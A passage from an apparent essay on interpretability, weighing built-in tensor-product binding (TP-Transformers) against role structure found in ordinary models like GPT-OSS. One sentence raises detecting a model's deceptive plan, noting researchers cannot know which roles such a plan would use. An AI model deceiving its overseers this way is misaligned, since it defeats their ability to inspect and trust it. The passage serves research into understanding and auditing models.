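Critics disagree about what to conclude. Dan Hendrycks, who had long doubted that researchers could reverse-engineer large networks, replied to the DeepMind post that the outcome was foreseeable. The 2026 forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the new approach. It argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives on a task, they will favor methods for controlling models and neglect understanding them. The warning is fair, because an intervention can fix a known problem without revealing an unknown one. But Rudin's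 objection to unreliable explanations applies less to the Sonnet test, since the researchers discovered that their evaluation was misleading without having to explain the whole model.

### What binding in ordinary models means for design

The discovery of filler-role structure in ordinary language models has two opposite implications for the strategy. The first is that built-in binding is less necessary than it seemed. If GPT-OSS already organises its vectors by role, researchers can study and edit those roles without giving up capability or persuading developers to adopt a new architecture. Existing tools may also recover much of this structure. For example, Zhang and McCoy used fitted TPRs to predict how a model's vector changes when one word of a sentence changes. For solving analogies between sentences, these predictions worked at least as well as differences between the model's own vectors.

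A weakness of this reading is that the GPT-OSS experiments relied on roles that the researchers supplied. Researchers looking for deception couldn't supply the roles, because they don't know which ones a deceptive plan would use.

McCoy and colleagues favour the other implication, at least as a view of intelligence. They argue that if networks develop symbolic structure without anyone building it in, that structure must be important. A designer could conclude that binding is the right structure to build in, because the network would then start with something it otherwise learns imperfectly.

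Smolensky and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of five digits, but left out every sequence with a 1 in first place, a 2 in second place, and so on. They tested 100 copies of each type of network on all possible sequences. None of the older recurrent networks was perfect, while about a third of the ordinary Transformers and more than two thirds of the TP-Transformers were. The TP-Transformer's built-in roles thus made it more likely that a network would handle new combinations correctly. That would help with safety, since developers can't test every combination in advance. However, copying digits is a very simple task, and a network can generalise well without having readable roles.

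If ordinary Transformers develop their own roles, a TP-Transformer may also develop its own, in the state that its residual connections carry past the built-in roles. This would be a problem for built-in binding, because the network would have two systems of roles and people might be reading the less important one. Researchers could check this by fitting TPRs to that state and editing the fitted roles while leaving the built-in role vectors unchanged. If the network's answers changed as predicted, it would be using structure that its designers had not exposed.
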